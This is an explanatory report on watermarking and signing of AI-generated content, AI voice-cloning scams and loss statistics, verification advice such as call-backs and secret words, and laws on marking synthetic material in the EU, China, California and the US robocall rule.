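The large developers began marking text widely in the second half of 2026, mainly to comply with EU rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to follow those rules, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

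| Company | What it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Anyone, for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | Images and audio; text in the EU, and elsewhere if a developer asks for it | Anyone, for images and audio; access for text starts with researchers |
| Anthropic | Text worldwide, and supported files | Anyone, for files; approved organisations, for text |

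Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector also recognises marked content from some other companies, but a clean scan can't prove that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector will soon cover Apple's models too. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content now carry its watermark (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*), but that figure doesn't show what share of all synthetic material is marked.

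The most important change for voice fraud came in June, when the voice company ElevenLabs adopted SynthID for its audio, as Sood (2026) reports in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. OpenAI did the same for its own audio at the end of July. In several experiments, listeners could hardly tell ElevenLabs' clones from real voices. A watermark could identify such a clone even if it had no audible fault, provided the mark survived the phone line.

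Anthropic has gone furthest in marking text. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists watermarks for all the company's recent models and several older ones, including Claude Opus 3. On some of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

The people most likely to need a text check often can't get one. The organisations approved to use Claude's check include regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions, but an individual with a doubtful letter has no access. Even an approved organisation has to ask each company separately. Puccetti suggests a central service that would look for a signed record and, if there was none, send the text to every participating company. The false alarms would add up, though. If ten companies each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their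 errors were independent, nearly 10% of human texts would get at least one false flag. The service would therefore need a much stricter threshold than any single company does.

### Marking the synthetic or authenticating the genuine

One approach is to mark synthetic material and treat the rest as probably genuine. The other is to sign genuine material when a person records or publishes it and treat the rest as unverified. The C2PA standard can support either approach.

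Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the doubtful recordings a newsroom receives are synthetic. Its software wrongly finds a watermark in 0.1% of genuine recordings, and forgers get valid signatures marking 0.1% of synthetic ones as genuine.

| What the newsroom looks for | Chance that the recording is synthetic if found | Chance if not found |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark that 90% of synthetic recordings carry | 99% | 1.1% |
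| A watermark that 10% of synthetic recordings carry | 92% | 9.1% |
| A signature that 20% of genuine recordings carry | 0.06% | 12.2% |

The first row might describe jokes and advertisements that people make with popular services, and the second might describe fraud. Finding a watermark is strong evidence in both cases, but finding no watermark is reassuring only in the first. The newsroom usually can't tell which row applies.

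A few developers can mark billions of synthetic items without any effort from the public. Marks make it possible to identify synthetic material from people who don't think to hide what they used, and platforms can use them to label content automatically. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that marking would help developers keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models. CEPA considers the case for marking stronger for voices and pictures than for text, because a fake recording misleads people about whether an event happened.

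The case for signing genuine material is that it gives people the right incentives. A forger benefits from removing a watermark but gains nothing by removing a signature, since that only produces another unsigned file. An honest news agency wants to keep its signature attached. Signing also doesn't depend on the cooperation of everyone who makes a voice-cloning tool, and it won't become obsolete when a better tool appears.

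The main weakness of signing is that most genuine recordings have no signature, and platforms strip the signatures from many that do. As signing becomes more common, an unsigned recording will look more suspicious, which would be unfair to people with older phones or to a source who removed the record to stay anonymous. If 80% of genuine recordings in the example had a signature, an unsigned one would have a 36% chance of being synthetic, even though forgers had changed nothing.

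Signing works less well for writing, because no device can capture how an essay was composed the way a camera captures a scene. A newspaper's signature on an article shows that the paper published those exact words and takes responsibility for them, but a chatbot may still have drafted them.

On a phone call, neither approach shows whether the caller is the customer, which is what the bank most needs to know. A customer who has lost the ability to speak may have good reason to use a synthetic voice, and a fraudster may use their own voice.

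## What do laws and official advice rely on against fake voices and text?

In May 2026, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that the mother followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She discovered the fraud when she called her daughter, who had been at work throughout.

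AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026) describes a similar call to a retired music teacher in Florida in July 2025. She heard what sounded like her daughter, sobbing that she had been in an accident and broken her nose. A man posing as a police officer then demanded a $15,000 bond, which the teacher gave to a courier in cash. When the callers asked for another $30,000, her 16-year-old grandson checked a locator app and saw that his mother was at work.

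In both calls a man did most of the talking and the daughter's voice spoke only a few sentences, so there was little chance of a misread price or date. Sobbing would also hide most faults of intonation. Neither account includes a technical analysis, so the belief that software made the voice rests mainly on how convincing it was. Calling the daughter would have exposed the fraud even if the voice had been an actor's.

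Frauds against companies can be more elaborate. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of stealing more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, they used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The impostor then referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the group also impersonated, and the employee wired the money to an account the group controlled. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026) adds that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. These are allegations, and the three were awaiting extradition when prosecutors announced the charges.

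An employee who checked the story carelessly, by calling the fake lawyers, would have heard it confirmed. Calling the real chief executive or the law firm's switchboard on a number found independently would probably have stopped the payment.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. It is the first of these annual reports to give losses for AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Most of the money had nothing to do with a relative's cloned voice:

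| Type of AI-related complaint | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise, including fake executives | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including fake relatives in distress | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Calls from supposed relatives in distress account for just over $5 million. The other categories include fake profiles, chatbot scripts and celebrity videos as well as voices, so none of these figures measures losses to voice cloning alone.

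The total depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, because all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion. That is plausible, but the $8 billion figure doesn't prove it, since many of those frauds may have used no AI. Victims can also wrongly blame AI. The $129 million in the November indictment is about four times the year's total for AI-related business email compromise. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the alleged scheme lasted 19 months and had victims outside the United States, but the official count probably misses a great deal of AI-related fraud.

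Broader surveys report much larger losses. Arshad cites an estimate by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Of the scams reported in the survey, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. Because that percentage counts scams rather than money, it can't be used to calculate losses from AI scams. The Star-Telegram reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. These figures include scams in which impostors used their own voices.

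Scammers posing as relatives account for a small part of reported impersonation. AARP describes a Microsoft analysis of fraud reports in which 20,400 impostor scams involved supposed businesses or government agencies and 700 involved supposed relatives. Someone who has never heard the real official speak can't compare the caller's voice with the official's.

### Advice to listen

US agencies give the public two kinds of advice. One is to listen for something wrong with the voice. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice to tell a loved one from a voice clone. The CFTC's *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, a notice from the regulator of US futures markets, gives the same advice and adds inflection as another thing to listen for. The Boston Police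 Department's *BPD Community Alert* tells people to check for "AI voice glitches" and unnatural speech.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) still recommends listening to tone and word choice, but undermines that advice with a new clause, "as they can sound nearly identical". A July 2026 FBI notice about criminals posing as its staff contains the same sentence. The 2024 and 2025 notices also recommend a secret word and an independent call-back, but the list in the July notice includes neither.

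Studies of listeners give little support to this advice. If a call had a 50% chance of using a cloned voice, a voice that sounded real to a typical listener in Barrington and colleagues' experiment would still have a 37% chance of being a clone. With the cleaned-up clones that Lavan and colleagues used, the chance would be 48%, almost the same as before listening.

Judging a caller by voice can also make people reject genuine calls. A daughter who really has broken her nose won't sound like herself, and her mother may mistake her voice for a clone.

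Word choice is more useful than tone if the listener knows the speaker well. A reader commenting on the FTC's website in 2023 described a voicemail in which a friend, supposedly jailed in Mexico, swore and kept repeating "ya know", which the friend never did. The voice also had a metallic echo. The reader found out the voicemail was fake by calling the friend, who was at work. Signs like these are a good reason to check, but failing to notice any doesn't justify paying.

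### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The other kind of advice doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. The FTC (2023) tells people not to trust the voice and to call the person back on a number they know is right, or to try a relative or friend if nobody answers. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* gives the same advice for callers who demand secrecy, and suggests that anyone who doesn't want to hang up ask a question only the real person could answer.

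European advice is similar. In its guidance on chief-executive fraud, Europol, the EU's police agency, advises employees to consult a competent colleague about a doubtful transfer, even if the caller has asked for discretion. In the United Kingdom, customers of participating banks can hang up on a suspicious caller and dial 159, which connects them to their own bank.

These checks work against a perfect clone, but each can fail in other ways:

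| Check | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The real person doesn't answer, or the victim uses a number the caller supplied |
| Agreeing a secret word | Somebody forgets it under stress or reveals it to a fraudster |
| Asking a personal question | The answer is on social media |
| Requiring a second approval | The second person relies on the first, or on the same fake call |

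The FTC's sample questions, about a person's dog or last Thanksgiving, are rather weak because many people post the answers online. A better question is about something recent and private. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped an impersonator by asking about a book, a case mentioned in ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*.

A secret word can be much stronger evidence than a listener's impression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real relative remembers the word 90% of the time and a fraudster knows it 1% of the time. The relative is then 90 times as likely as the fraudster to give the right word, and the fraudster is about ten times as likely as the relative to fail. In most listening tests, people were about twice as likely to call a voice fake when it was fake as when it was real. Better voice software does not change how often the relative or the fraudster knows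 the word.

The person still needs a chance to ask. In the Martinez call, the man played the daughter's voice, cut it off and ordered the mother not to speak. He also asked whether anyone was with her. A fraudster who keeps victims on the line stops them from calling back or talking to a sceptical relative, so a family might agree in advance to hang up if a caller demands that they stay on the phone.

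Companies can make the check compulsory, so that it doesn't depend on a worried employee's judgement. The second approver has to contact the supposed sender separately, because another employee who joined a faked call would see the same fakes. In a 2024 case that Arshad also describes, a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected that a message was fraudulent but paid about $25.6 million after a video call with several apparent colleagues, all of them fake.

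Speed matters once the money has left. In 2025 the FBI recovery team handled 3,900 incidents of all kinds, involving attempted thefts of $1.16 billion, and got 58% of the money frozen, though banks can't freeze cash collected by a courier.

### Who has to mark synthetic material?

Marking laws mainly bind companies that make or distribute generators, while the US robocall rule binds callers. The main duties are:

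| Law | Who must act | What it covers | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators, and professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | Sound, images, video and text | Standard editing aids, text under human editorial responsibility, some uses in criminal investigations |
| China's labelling measures | Generator services, platforms, and users who post synthetic content | Sound, images, video, text and virtual scenes | A user can ask for output without a visible or audible label |
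| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Sound, images and video | Text, and smaller providers |
| US robocall rule | Callers who use an artificial voice | Telephone calls | Emergencies, and calls to people who have consented |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark output so that software can recognise it as synthetic, as far as this is technically feasible. In May, the European Parliament and the Council had agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to meet this requirement. Providers must also design systems that talk to people, such as phone agents, to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source software doesn't apply to either duty. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's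 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission also arranged a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Its first draft, published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed records and hidden watermarks. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey Article 50 and show that its own method works.

A fraudster won't announce that a call is a deepfake, so the disclosure duty is no protection. The marking duty could help if the fraudster uses a large commercial service and the watermark survives the phone network, because investigators with a good copy of the recording might then identify the service. But a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

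China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. They require a label that people can see or hear, such as a spoken notice in a synthetic recording, as well as a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. If a user asks for output without the visible or audible label, the service must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. That record could help police trace a fraudster who used a Chinese service. The measures also forbid malicious removal or forgery of labels, but fraudsters have little reason to obey.

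California postponed its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The Act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems generate, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free tool for checking it. Duties for large online platforms begin in January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028. The Act does not cover text, so it does not address false claims of authorship. Voice-cloning companies with fewer than a million monthly users are also exempt from the provider duties.

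None of these marking duties requires a company to check that the person whose voice it clones has agreed. Arshad cites a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment of six voice-cloning products. Four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and relied on a checkbox where users declared they had the legal right to clone the voice.

### Robocalls and caller ID

The US rule on robocalls applies to the caller. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller generally needs the recipient's consent to use one. The rule covers a fraudster who plays a cloned voice to a stranger, and the recipient can sue for at least $500 per call, but only if someone can find the caller.

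The rule is less clear about a fraudster who speaks live through voice conversion software, since a person is talking throughout. Courts may also read the law differently from the FCC, because the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts in civil cases don't have to follow the agency's interpretation.

Caller-ID authentication deals with another part of the fraud, the false number on the recipient's screen. The American system, STIR/SHAKEN, works like a signed record for a call. The phone company where the call starts adds a digital signature and one of three ratings, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature:

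- An A rating means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- A B rating means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
- A C rating means only that the call entered its network at a known point, for example from abroad.

The signature authenticates the caller's number but not the voice, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get an A rating. The signature also depends on internet-based phone networks, and older equipment on the route can drop it.

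The rating is only as reliable as the company that gives it. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The phone company Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A rating, and later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case against it. The FCC fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

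Better caller ID would not have helped either mother, because both calls came from numbers they didn't recognise. Caller ID also doesn't cover messaging apps, and the FBI reports that people impersonating senior US officials usually make contact by text message and then ask to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The FCC is expanding phone companies' duties to know who their customers are and which other companies send them calls. That could make it harder for criminals to get phone numbers, however convincing their fake voices are.

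### Evidence in courts, universities and journals

American courts still allow a witness who has heard someone speak to identify that person's voice on a recording, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901. This only gets the recording admitted, and the other side can dispute it. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's, and an honest witness could easily do the same. An odd pause or a misread number is equally weak evidence that a recording is fake. Phone records, the original file and the device that made it would be better evidence of who spoke and whether the recording is genuine.

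Courts can act on an invented reference without deciding who wrote the document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not in itself improper. The lawyers were at fault for submitting false decisions and standing by them after the court questioned them, so the false citations were strong evidence of the misconduct.

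A university that charges a student with cheating has to show who did the work. In 2023, USA Today reported that a professor at the University of California, Davis, had accused a history student of cheating after the detector GPTZero flagged the student's exam. The university later cleared the student.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main UK exam boards, tells schools to consider a detector's result alongside all other available information about whether work is the student's own. A teacher might compare the essay with the student's earlier work, read the drafts or ask the student to explain the argument. Like the call-back, these checks still work when the text contains no slip. They also give an honest student a way to answer the accusation, which a detector's score alone does not.

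Publishers can also separate responsibility for a text from the question of whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any parts an AI tool produced. An editor who confirms that a reference is false can therefore demand a correction or reject the paper, whether the mistake came from a chatbot or from someone else's bibliography. The editor needs further evidence, such as leftover chatbot code, drafts or the authors' own account of how they wrote the paper, to accuse them of hiding their use of a chatbot.
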